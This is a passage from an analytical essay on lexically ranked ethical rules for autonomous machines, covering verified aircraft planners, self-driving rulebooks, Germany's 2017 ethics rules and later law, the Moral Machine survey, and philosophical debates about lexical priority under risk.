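In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left over the runway lights, turn right toward a member of the airport staff, or continue toward a manned aircraft crossing ahead. It turns left. Hitting a manned aircraft is ranked as worse than hitting people on the ground, perhaps because an aircraft can carry many passengers. But the ranking would be the same even if the manned aircraft held one pilot and a crowd stood beside the runway.

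### What the model checker proved

Model checking tests a program by exploring every state it can reach. Dennis and colleagues applied it to a case in which a second aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner offers three options: a left turn, which breaks only the right-turn rule; a return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft; and an emergency landing, which carries that risk and others. The program tries the left turn first, then returns to base when the intruder matches the turn.

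The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each manoeuvre could succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the program chose an option that violated a concern, every other untried option violated one at least as serious. Checking each property involved 54 states and took under half a minute. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes the guarantee as choosing the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner overlooks the people in a field, the aircraft can land on them without violating the verified property.

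The proof also takes the ranking as given. For the brake failure, the text of the earlier paper gives a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4 and damage to the unmanned one rank 1, but the printed code reverses these numbers. This is presumably a slip, since the reported choice is the left turn. A program that used the printed numbers would steer at the manned aircraft, and a check against the same numbers would not detect the error. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, similarly warns that a single typing error could reverse a different robot's priorities.

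Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish whether a program obeys its ranking from whether the ranking is right. In one study they co-wrote, a robot followed the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting the robot third. A model checker showed that the robot broke the third law only if every alternative broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher say that this check did not validate the laws against the values of the people concerned.

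They also tested the ranking for the aircraft. They added an empty field to the landing sites and had the model checker go through every combination. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft used the road only when the empty field was unavailable. A test like this can reveal results the designers didn't want, but only in the cases the designers think of. None of these combinations would have revealed that the program doesn't distinguish between one person and 20.

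Nallur objects that the aircraft study assumes a single context, which the designers foresaw, and only one applicable plan. His point about plans seems mistaken, because the program exists to choose between several. His point about contexts is fair, and Dennis and colleagues raise it themselves. If two phases of a flight overlap, each has its own ranking, and there may be no rule for comparing a concern in one with a concern in the other.

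A ranking is also limited by the options it receives. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) note that most ethical programs only veto or rank what another part of the system proposes. They report that researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab wanted the ethical part to request more options if none was good enough. A system could start such a search when no option satisfies the first rank, "no death". The aircraft requests new routes only after its ordinary plans have run out, and if all the new ones endanger people, it takes the least bad.

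### Counting people or comparing sets

The aircraft program counts violations at each rank. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* offers this as one of two methods and gives a stricter alternative. Both go down the priority levels until two plans differ, and they part ways over how to compare the plans at that level:

- In the quantitative ordering, the better plan satisfies more values.
- In the qualitative ordering, the better plan satisfies every value the other one does and at least one more.

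Suppose the top level contains six values, one for the survival of each person in the Bystander case. Throwing the switch satisfies five and watching satisfies one, so the quantitative ordering selects throwing the switch. The qualitative ordering selects neither, because the man on the side track is not among the five. Lower levels can't decide between them, since the program uses those levels only when two plans satisfy exactly the same values above. If Hank had a working brake, all six people would live, and both orderings would select braking.

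The qualitative ordering thus has something like the first rank of the three-rank rule but not the third. Taurek, who would toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five, could accept it. A machine that used the ordering would need another way to choose between plans that the ordering does not compare, such as a coin toss.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* also lets a designer place the machine's own goals, such as finishing a delivery, at any level of the ranking. It recommends limiting this choice in practice so that a goal can't override a safety value.

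### Rulebooks for driving

In 2019 engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, proposed a similar structure for cars and called it a rulebook. Each rule scores a possible path for the car by how badly the path breaks that rule, with zero for no violation. The rules are ranked, so avoiding a collision with a person can come before staying in the lane, and staying in the lane before a comfortable ride. The people writing a rulebook can also leave two rules unranked if they have no view about which matters more.

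Scores let a rule take account of how many people a collision would injure, which the aircraft program can't do. But they make ties less common, so the lower rules, which only break ties, rarely affect the choice. Suppose the top rule requires the car to stay 1.5 metres away from pedestrians and its score is the shortfall. The car would then pass at 1.40 metres rather than 1.39, even if the extra centimetre meant scraping a row of parked cars. Rounding the shortfall to the nearest half metre would remove this problem, but two nearly identical paths on either side of a rounding boundary would still get different scores.

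A published rulebook sets out which actions a car should choose over others, but it isn't evidence of how any car on the road behaves in a crash.

### The German rules of 2017

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote 20 rules for the government, several of them about accidents a car can't avoid. A former constitutional judge led the commission, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and managers from carmakers.

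The table sets the commission's rules beside the three ranks.

| Three-rank rule | Closest German rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | Accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | Covers injuries as well as deaths |
| No intentional killing | Do not offset victims against one another, and do not sacrifice people who took no part in creating the risk | Covers side-effect killings |
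| Save the most lives | General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" | A qualified permission, not a duty |

Suppose a car can either hit a parked van or break a pedestrian's leg. The three-rank rule gives no basis for choosing between them, because nobody dies in either case. The German rule requires the car to hit the van.

The commission saw a difficulty with this priority, because damage to property can itself injure people, for instance if a road tanker spills its oil or a city loses its power. A car would have to predict such effects to minimise injuries reliably. The commission kept the simple priority anyway, because engineers can program it now and it should reduce harm in most cases. That is a sensible defence of a ranked rule, but it depends on how well cars can predict the effects of a crash.

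The rules also forbid any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The three-rank rule gives the same result without a separate ban, since its last rank counts every life equally.

### Offsetting victims

The ban on offsetting resembles the second rank, no intentional killing, but is broader. To explain the ban, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving cites a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act. The case concerned airliners that terrorists had hijacked to use as weapons. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce those sacrificed to mere instruments.

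Under double effect, the passengers' deaths are a side effect of shooting down such a plane rather than a means, because shooting it down would protect the people on the ground just as well if it were empty. If the passengers would die anyway, shooting it down also leads to fewer deaths, so the three-rank rule requires it, but the court forbids it. The commission likewise refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, which puts it closer to the rule "do not kill" than to the second rank.

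Yet the commission also says that designers may program cars to minimise the number of people injured or killed. It argues that nobody knows at the time of programming who the victims will be, so if the program lowers the risk equally for every road user, it was in the interest even of those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. A member of the commission makes the same distinction in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. He says the hijacked plane contains real people whom we can identify, while general programming doesn't select anyone in advance.

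Taurek accepted the same kind of argument for the Coast Guard captain's ship, and it has the same limit here. Someone who always walks home alone from a night shift is never in the larger group. A car that swerves to spare the larger group would kill that person, who would otherwise have been safe, so swerving doesn't reduce everyone's risk equally.

A program for minimising casualties has no effect until an emergency occurs, when it steers the car toward the smaller group. The car then does what the ban on offsetting describes. The commission can reply that the decision was made earlier, when the victims were unknown, but a person standing alone in front of the car could reasonably ask why the earlier moment is the one that counts.

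The commission thought that choosing the fewest deaths might be reasonable when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only issue is how many innocent people the car can save. But its members couldn't agree on that case and asked for further research.

### Passengers, pedestrians and the law since 2017

The three-rank rule ignores whether a person is a passenger or a bystander. If a car with five passengers could avoid a fatal crash only by mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian, the rule would require it to do so, because the pedestrian's death would be a side effect rather than an intentional killing. The German rules forbid this, because they do not allow people who help create a traffic risk, as the passengers do, to sacrifice people who have no part in it.

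The commission had more trouble with the opposite case, in which a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can spare them only by driving over a cliff and killing its one occupant. The car should drive over the cliff if the aim is to save the most lives. The commission says that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life for others merely because they use a car, and it dislikes a programmer deciding this for the occupant. But the car may not sacrifice the children either if they count as uninvolved, and the rules don't rank these two considerations.

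Germany's Act on Automated Driving came into force on 21 June 2017, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport. The commission's report came out the same month. *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, says that on 23 August the government adopted an action plan for carrying out the rules.

In 2021, a further amendment to the Road Traffic Act made part of these rules law for driverless cars. Such a car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and if it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The amendment does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims, so it doesn't settle whether a car may kill one person to save five.

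The act also requires a human "technical supervisor". In the text published by the German justice ministry, this is a person who can switch off the car while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. A supervisor has time to help a car that has stopped in front of an obstacle, but not one that is a second away from a collision.

### What millions of people wanted the car to do

The Moral Machine, an online survey, asked the public about such collisions. Visitors chose between two pictures of a car whose brakes had failed. In one it stayed on course and in the other it swerved, and different characters died in each. The victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They could be people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally or illegally. In 2018, Edmond Awad and others published an analysis of nearly 40 million decisions. The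 strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

Wright reports that most people would have the car swerve and kill one person to avoid killing five. They also tended to favour women over men, higher-status people over lower-status people, and the fit over the overweight. The preferences differed somewhat between cultures.

This supports counting lives, but it is not evidence for the rest of the three-rank rule. In the pictures with human victims on both sides, somebody dies whatever the car does, and no death helps anyone else survive, so the options always tie on the first two ranks. The results also don't rank the other considerations, because they are averages over many combinations of victims and show what people prefer when everything else is equal. A lexical order would have to specify whether one child outranks two adults,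 and a general preference for the young doesn't settle that. The survey also didn't let people answer that the choice should be random.

In a 2022 chapter, Wright calls the results "at best irrelevant" to what a car should do. Wright considers the preferences for saving more people, or people rather than animals, morally banal, and thinks a car that acted on the preferences about sex or status would fail to treat people as equals. The German rules also exclude those preferences. A defender of the survey could limit its use to questions that equal respect leaves open, such as whether to count lives. But someone would first have to decide which answers to discard, and couldn't base that decision on the survey.

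### Duties that others may enforce

Wright's alternative comes from Immanuel Kant, who divided moral duties into two kinds. Others may force a person to fulfil duties of right, such as keeping a contract. They may not enforce duties of virtue, such as helping others, because people can reasonably disagree about what these duties require in a particular case. When people disagree about their rights, no individual has the authority to impose an answer, so public law has to provide one, and it takes priority over anyone's private ethical judgment.

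In Footbridge, the law has already decided that the large man has a right not to die for the sake of the five. Someone who believes pushing him would be best must still respect that decision. This reasoning forbids pushing him, as the second rank does, but it doesn't depend on whether his death would be a means or a side effect.

An automated car is in the same position as Wright's trolley driver, not Hank, because the law already requires whoever is driving to drive safely. If there were five people in its lane and one in the other, the car would breach a legal duty whichever lane it took.

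Wright thinks a legitimate public authority must resolve such a conflict, within the limits of equal freedom, and doesn't think philosophy can. Different places may resolve it differently. American states, for example, disagree about whether people partly to blame for an accident can still claim compensation. On this view, a car could rightly swerve toward one person in one country and stay on course in another.

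The approach suits machines well, since a car can obey the law without having motives. It would also stop each manufacturer from programming in its own moral theory. But it helps a programmer least where the law gives no rule. For example, the German commission failed to agree, and the later statute doesn't mention numbers. For the driver's conflict, Wright falls back on a rule of violating as few people's rights as possible, which in these cases means counting lives. Until the law settles the question, the car therefore follows something close to the third rank, saving the most lives.

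### Does a vehicle's planner intend anything?

The second rank applies only if a vehicle can kill intentionally. The aircraft program is a belief-desire-intention agent, which stores information treated as true, the goals it was given and the goals it is now pursuing. Its programmers use "intention" to mean a list of steps attached to an event or a goal. The program ranks options only by which concerns they might violate, without using these lists.

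A designer could use them, though. An inspector could read the steps of a plan and check whether any of them works only by hitting a person. This would be a thin sense of intention, but the second rank requires no more than that in the case of Ian's shove. The check would be much harder to apply to a planner that adds up penalties for many possible paths and takes the one with the lowest total, because such a planner has no separate list of steps to inspect. The formal definitions tried on the looping track could still be used if somebody supplied a model of what causes what.

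Designers could also specify the machine's intentions themselves. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect, with the intended consequences of each action listed by its designers. When a fire breaks out at night, the house should switch on the lights and tell everyone to leave. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and the lights a value of −1 for the electricity they use. The residents needed the lights to see their way out. This made the lights, which counted as a harm, a means to the escape, so the doctrine prevented the house from evacuating the residents.

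The three-rank rule would have avoided this mistake because its second rank covers only killings, not every small harm, but the example still shows how easily a label can be wrong. Dennis and Fisher say that the researchers who built the system couldn't agree on a solution. They now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights rather than a means to the escape.

Even with perfect labels, the second rank would rarely change what a car does. Suppose a car's brakes fail on a hill above a crowded crossing, and it can stop only by hitting a parked van with somebody asleep inside. An empty van would stop the car just as well, so the sleeper's death is a side effect, like that of Jack, who stood in front of the rock. A human body is seldom heavy enough to stop a car, so almost every death that a car can cause while saving others will be a side effect. An armed drone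 is different because its mission can require that people die.

The three-rank rule would therefore have the car hit the van to save the people at the crossing. The German commission would object that the sleeper took no part in creating the danger. A designer who agrees would have to add a separate protection for bystanders and rank it above the number of lives saved, because defining intention more carefully wouldn't protect the sleeper.

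## A figure that may be a person and the problem of risk

It is dark, and Ian can't tell whether the heavy figure next to him on the footbridge is a person or a mannequin. Shoving it onto the track would stop the trolley and save the five either way. Suppose also that a sixth person on the track will die whatever Ian does. His options then tie on the first rank, "no death", so the second rank, "no intentional killing", comes next. *K* is 0 if he watches. If he shoves the figure, *K* is 1 if it is a person and 0 if it is a mannequin, and Ian has only a probability that it is a person.

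Telling Ian to go by the facts would not help, because he doesn't know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. Either B or C is the best drug, but she should clearly prescribe A. Ian, too, needs a rule he can apply with the evidence he has.

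Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who gives a consideration lexical priority can treat probabilities in three ways, and that each leads to trouble. For Ian, they are:

- Any chance of killing a person decides the matter. Ian has to watch even if the chance is one in a billion, so five people die to protect what is almost certainly a mannequin.
- Only certainty decides it. If the figure is 99.9 per cent likely to be a person, Ian may still shove it to save enough lives. Hardly anything is ever certain, so the ban almost never applies.
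- The ban applies above some cut-off, such as 10 per cent. Below that, the number of lives decides.

### Whether Ian would be killing on purpose

The first answer might seem acceptable for a ban that covers only intentional killing. Driving to work carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, but the driver doesn't aim at the death or use it as a means. Most actions would therefore pass even a very strict ban. Huemer considers this defence of double effect. A military pilot may not know whether his bombs will kill civilians, but he may know that he doesn't intend them to.

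Some intentions could be unconscious, so people may be wrong about their own. Huemer thinks a defender could avoid this problem by restricting the ban to conscious intentions. His main objection concerns uncertainty about the victims. He imagines a terror bomber who says he never intended to harm innocent people, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been an enemy soldier.

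Ian could similarly say that he needs a heavy object and a mannequin would do. But he could say this even if he knew that the figure was a person, so the excuse would permit the ordinary Footbridge killing too. Defenders of double effect would have to reply that it's enough for Ian to shove the figure deliberately when he has good reason to think it is a person. They would then have to say how likely this must be before he has good reason, so appealing to intention leads back to the original question.

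### The chance that anyone dies

The first rank has the same problem. In a version of the case without the sixth person, nobody dies if Ian shoves a mannequin. If the figure is 99 per cent likely to be a person, shoving it has a 99 per cent chance of causing a death, while watching makes five deaths certain. If the first rank requires the option with the lowest chance of any death, Ian must therefore shove, so the ban on intentional killing is never applied.

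Ranking by the lowest chance of any death also ignores how many people might die. Suppose one option carries a 10 per cent chance that 100 people die and the other a 20 per cent chance that one person dies. This ranking puts the first option ahead, although its expected number of deaths (the average over many such cases) is 10, compared with 0.2 for the second. The table shows which option the rule selects if neither involves an intentional killing and the third rank minimizes expected deaths.

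| How the first rank treats probabilities | Option selected | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the lowest chance of any death | 10% chance that 100 die | 10 |
| Count a chance above 15% as a death | 10% chance that 100 die | 10 |
| Count any chance as a death | 20% chance that one dies | 0.2 |
| Count only certainty as a death | 20% chance that one dies | 0.2 |

The last two readings give the better result only because the options tie on the first rank. Counting only certain deaths gives the wrong result in other cases, such as ranking a 99 per cent chance of 100 deaths above the certain death of one person. Counting any chance of death as a death avoids this, but then almost every real option fails the first rank, so it no longer helps to choose between them.

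When outcomes are certain and the third rank counts all deaths, putting "no death" first never changes the choice. Under risk it can, and in these examples it makes the choice worse. A designer would do better to leave "no death" out of the ranking and keep it as an instruction to look for more options.

### One skier, then two

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody is certain whether he is endangering them on purpose. Jackson and Smith use the case to challenge absolutism, the view that some kinds of action are wrong whatever the consequences. They assume that an absolutist would permit killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, so the absolutist has to say how likely the skier's innocence must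 be to make shooting him wrong.

Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow someone to shoot even an innocent skier who threatens others, so he prefers the example of a criminal court. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that knowingly punishing an innocent person could never be right. A court that required certainty would never convict anybody, but courts with any lower standard will almost certainly punish some innocent people in the long run.

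The second rank bans the intentional killing of anyone, so the skier's innocence would matter only if a designer exempted deliberate attackers. The problem with cut-offs affects the rule with or without that exemption. Jackson and Smith illustrate it by adding a second skier, in a case that *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) restates. Each skier is about to kill a different group of ten, and each one's chance of being innocent is slightly below the cut-off, so the cut-off permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the cut-off, so shooting both seems to be forbidden.

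The same happens on two footbridges with a cut-off of 10 per cent. On each, five people are in danger and there is a 6 per cent chance, independent of the other footbridge, that the figure next to Ian is a person. Each push is below the cut-off and so is allowed. If Ian makes both, the chance that he kills someone is 1 − 0.94 × 0.94, or about 11.6 per cent, which is above the cut-off. With ten such footbridges it would be about 46 per cent.

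Huemer says this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If one act is right whether or not the agent does a second, and the second is right whether or not the agent does the first, then doing both should be right too. A bomb disposal expert may be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, while cutting both would set it off. The principle doesn't cover that case, because each cut changes what the other does. Ian's pushes don't affect each other.

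A defender of the cut-off could deny that the pushes are morally independent and allow Ian a total risk of 10 per cent. After the first push he would have to let the second group die. Huemer replies that this would rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large society. Even if each conviction carried only a thousandth of the permitted risk, millions of trials would exceed the total. If each juror had a personal allowance, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. One jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt and another 99 per cent sure, because of a verdict it had reached in an earlier trial.

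Machines make this harder, because many of them can run the same program. If 500 rail machines shared one allowance, two incidents like Ian's would exceed it, and all the other machines would have to stand by. If each machine had its own allowance, a company could get more permission to risk killing people by buying more machines.

Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, criticizes cut-offs even for single choices. Suppose an agent may not go above a 20 per cent risk of killing someone. One intervention raises five people's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent and a sixth person's chance of dying from 0 to 19 per cent. Another raises the five's chance of survival from 1 to 99 per cent and the sixth person's chance of dying from 19.9 to 20.01 per cent. The cut-off allows the first, which on average saves 0.5 lives and causes 0.19 additional deaths, but forbids the second, which saves 4.9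 lives and causes about 0.001 additional deaths.

A defender could answer by counting only the risk that the agent adds, which is 0.11 percentage points in the second case. This correction is sensible, but it would let an agent raise the same person's risk repeatedly, as long as each increase stayed within the limit.

### A limit on the risk to each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends an individualist version of the cut-off, which limits the risk to each person instead of the chance that someone will be a victim. On this version Ian may make both pushes, because neither exposes anyone to a risk above 6 per cent. This fits the idea that a ban on killing protects individuals. It also explains how courts can be permissible when they are almost certain to punish some innocent people, since each innocent person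 faces only a small risk.

Huemer examines a cut-off of this kind and finds that it doesn't completely remove the conflict, because several small risks may fall on the same person. Suppose Jack is hiding inside one of 20 identical costumes on 20 footbridges. Each push has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, but pushing all 20 figures would certainly kill him.

Huemer's main objection uses a war case with a cut-off of 10 per cent. A soldier in a just war can end the war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than would be lost.

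| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is 10.1% likely to be innocent | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, where there is a 10% chance that all are innocent and otherwise none are | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | 1,000,000 |

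Only shooting the brother breaks the limit. If the soldier had to choose between shooting him and the random destruction of a city, he would have to destroy the city. This is a very strong objection to using an individual limit alone. A designer could add a limit on the total risk, but then the problem with the two footbridges would return.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch also object that Jackson and Smith target absolutism. Tarsney quotes their remark that "hardly any (secular) contemporary deontologist is an absolutist", although he thinks Huemer gives a credible list of absolutists. The objection doesn't help the three-rank rule, because the rule gives the ban on intentional killing the kind of priority that Aboodi, Borer and Enoch say few philosophers defend.

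### Why a half?

Any cut-off seems arbitrary. If a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise is acceptable, why should 28 per cent be strictly forbidden? Tarsney tries to derive a cut-off from the principle of stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50 per cent chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

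Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. He assumes that keeping a promise is better than any amount of enjoyment and breaking one is worse than any lack of it. If there was no promise, going to the game would be better than painting. The table gives the chances if a promise is 50 per cent likely.

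| Option | As good as keeping a promise | At least as good as the game without a promise | At least as good as painting without a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Going to the game | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Painting is at least as good in every column and better in two, so it dominates. If the chance of a promise falls to 49 per cent, the game does better in the middle column, 0.51 to 0.49, and painting no longer dominates. The cut-off is therefore one half. The cut-off falls to 0.4 if there is also a one-in-three chance that the home team loses and spoils the afternoon.

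This doesn't apply to Ian, because Tarsney's result relies on counting a kept promise as a great good, and refraining from killing doesn't count as a good in the second rank. Watching next to a person and watching next to a mannequin both have *K* = 0 and the same number of deaths. Shoving always has some chance of a better result, since the figure may be a mannequin. Watching therefore never dominates, even if the figure is 99 per cent likely to be a person.

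A designer could add credit for each refusal to kill, but a machine might then seek out chances to refuse. Tarsney mentions his own result that such credit is unnecessary when the agent is also uncertain about many other things that affect the value of its options. The cut-off can then be arbitrarily close to zero, so the argument no longer gives a single fixed figure.

Tarsney admits that a threshold of one half is too lax for serious wrongs. A judge should worry about a 49 per cent chance that a defendant is innocent. Tarsney presents dominance as a minimum requirement, to which a deontologist may add stricter ones.

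For the two skiers, Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately and never adding up the risks of several choices, so someone who may shoot each skier may shoot both. He says the same about a marksman who could shoot them one at a time but could also hit both with a single bullet, because the marksman still decides about each of them. If one bullet through both were the only possible shot, there would be just one choice, and the combined risk would make it impermissible. Tarsney accepts that this is extremely counterintuitive, since shooting both with one bullet is permissible only if the marksman could also have shot them one at a time.

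Tarsney thinks an absolutist has to accept something at least as awkward, and argues for this with a series of cases. Suppose an agent may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten. A thousand agents may then each do this separately, although the chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996 per cent. If so, it seems that one agent may take all thousand risks, take them all at once, and take them by pressing a single button. There is little difference between that button and one that is certain to kill exactly ten innocent people, or between the second button and one that kills ten people whose names the agent knows. The agent may then kill ten people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is between a thousand choices made with one movement and a single choice with the same effects.

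Tarsney's proposal creates a difficulty for the designer of a machine, who chooses once whether to install a program that may go on to make a thousand separate choices. If the combined risk makes a single choice wrong, the proposal could permit each push and still forbid installing the program that makes them.

### Leaving out very small chances

Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, separates two problems that critics often treat as one. One comes from treating a death as infinitely bad. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease but may kill the patient, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Any positive chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so on this view the three drugs are equally bad and the doctor may prescribe any of them.

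Lexicographic expected utility avoids this by keeping a separate average for each rank. If the first number stands for deaths and the second for headaches, the drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the doctor must choose the third.

The other problem remains, because any risk of death outweighs any number of headaches. A short drive to buy painkillers for a friend might have a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. The drive scores (−0.00000001, 0), which is worse than (0, −1) for leaving the friend with a headache. It would still score worse if it relieved a million people's headaches. For the same reason, Ian has to watch if there is any chance that the figure is a person.

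Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations if they borrow more from decision theory. Martin Smith credits him with the idea of a "de minimis" threshold, below which an agent may ignore a risk. If the threshold is one in 5 million, the drive counts as having no chance of killing anyone, and buying the painkillers is permissible. Barrington calls this approach "discounting" in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) and says it lets absolutist theories give enough guidance under risk.

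Lee-Stronach would omit the ignored outcomes from the description of the decision. Smith prefers to keep them there and have the decision rule skip them, because new evidence can make them matter. Suppose a machine's camera images indicate a 99 per cent chance that the figure is a mannequin, 0.99 per cent that it is a statue and 0.01 per cent that it is a person, and the machine ignores chances below 0.1 per cent. If new evidence rules out a mannequin, the chance of a person rises to 1 per cent, which is too high to ignore. A program that had deleted "person" from its list would instead put the chance of a statue at 100 per cent.

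A threshold also makes the result depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. In one of Smith's examples, an agent can give a friend with a headache any of 10 million identical pills, of which one is deadly and the rest are painkillers. The chance of giving the deadly pill is one in 10 million, below the threshold of one in 5 million, so the agent may ignore it. But if a program lists each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome has that same chance, and ignoring them all would leave nothing to compare.

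Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes for being abnormal rather than for being improbable. A fatal crash on a short drive would be abnormal, so the agent can ignore it. Picking the deadly pill is presumably no more abnormal than picking any other, so the agent can't ignore that possibility. On this view, if one of a thousand identical figures in a warehouse were a person in costume, Ian couldn't ignore the chance that his figure was that person. Teaching a machine which outcomes are abnormal would be hard, since its sensors usually provide probabilities.

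Smith also describes a 2019 proposal by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach that still uses ordinary numbers. It assigns the first headache a badness of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. The total for any number of headaches is then less than 2, which is the badness of a death. A 1 per cent chance of a death has a badness of only 0.02, so it is worth taking to prevent a single headache. Smith objects that the proposal places different values on different people's well-being.

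The two footbridges show how serious that objection is. Suppose an intentional killing has a badness of 10, and successive deaths on the track have a badness of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On one footbridge, a 6 per cent chance of killing a person has an expected badness of 0.6 and letting five people die has a badness of about 0.97, so Ian shoves the figure. With two footbridges, the total is 1.2 if he shoves both figures, about 1.57 if he shoves one, and just under 1 if he shoves neither, because five more deaths add almost nothing to the first five. Ian therefore lets all ten die, although he would have saved either group if the other had not been in danger.

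In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues defended lexicographic utilities for AI as a way to rank an instruction to shut down above every task. They face a similar difficulty, because almost any useful action has some tiny chance of interfering with a later shutdown. If every such chance counted, their robot could hardly do anything. But the robot can't ignore probabilities either. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, when the human supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, a robot will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what the human wants.

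### Probabilities in the trolley programs

Huemer recommends giving up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight, a chance *p* of a violation has *p* times that weight. Suppose an intentional killing weighs as much as 50 deaths. A 6 per cent chance of an intentional killing then weighs as much as three deaths, so Ian may take that chance to save five people. Two such pushes together weigh as much as six deaths and save ten people, so he may make both. This removes the conflict between single and combined pushes, but it also permits Ian to kill a man he can see clearly if that saves more than 50 people.

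Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira took a similar step in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* when they combined their logic programs with P-log, a language for calculating probabilities. They offer the result as a proof of principle, not as an ethics for machines.

In the Bystander program, the five people may escape by helping each other. Each gets help with probability 0.6, and a helped person still dies with probability 0.4. Anyone who gets no help dies. Each person's chance of dying is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, so the chance that all five die is 0.64⁵, or 0.107. The program multiplies this by five to get 0.54 and compares it with the one death that throwing the switch would cause. Since 0.54 is less than 1, Hank watches. If helped people die with probability 0.6 instead, the chance that all five die rises to 0.254. Five times that is 1.27, so Hank throws the switch.

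The calculation leaves out every case in which one to four of the five people die. If each person has a 64 per cent chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 3.2, so the program has Hank accept 3.2 expected deaths to avoid one. If it compared expected deaths, Hank would throw the switch whenever each person's chance of dying was above 20 per cent.

The revised Footbridge program drops the ban on intentional killing and chooses the option with the higher expected utility. Ian can shove a man off the bridge, hoping the man will land near a switch, survive and turn the trolley away. But the man may die, or survive and take revenge. In one run, shoving scores −0.76 and watching −0.84, so Ian shoves. Raising the chance of revenge from 1 to 20 per cent lowers the score for shoving to −1.42, so Ian watches.

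In the most extreme run, the five are certain to die if Ian watches, and the man is certain to survive the fall and land near the switch. Ian still watches if the chance of revenge is 60 per cent. Han and colleagues say that the decision maker's own benefit and safety come first here. Under the three-rank rule, Ian's safety would matter only if the revenge might kill someone.

They also discuss a version of Loop in which the man on the side track might step off in time. They still count Ned's turn as intentional killing, because he would throw the switch only in the hope that the trolley hits the man. That classification is reasonable when the agent is unsure whether a plan will work, but it doesn't settle Ian's case, since Ian can hope that the figure is a mannequin and shove it anyway.

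Their jury program contains a more useful idea for Ian. It convicts only if the chance that a shove was intentional is above 0.95, and acquits only if the chance is below 0.6. If the jury knows only that the bridge wasn't slippery, the chance is 0.79, and the program gives no verdict until it has more evidence. A machine on a footbridge could also have two cut-offs. It might shove the figure if the chance that it was a person was below 1 per cent, refuse if the chance was above 10 per cent, and otherwise shine a light on the figure or shout at it. The risks of many pushes below 1 per cent would still add up, and the machine would need a default in case it didn't have enough evidence before the trolley arrived.

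## One killing against a very large number of deaths

Suppose a million people are on the track instead of five, and Ian knows exactly what each choice would lead to. Only the heavy man's body would stop the trolley. The second rank, "no intentional killing", still requires Ian to stand by, so the third rank, which would compare one death with a million, never applies.

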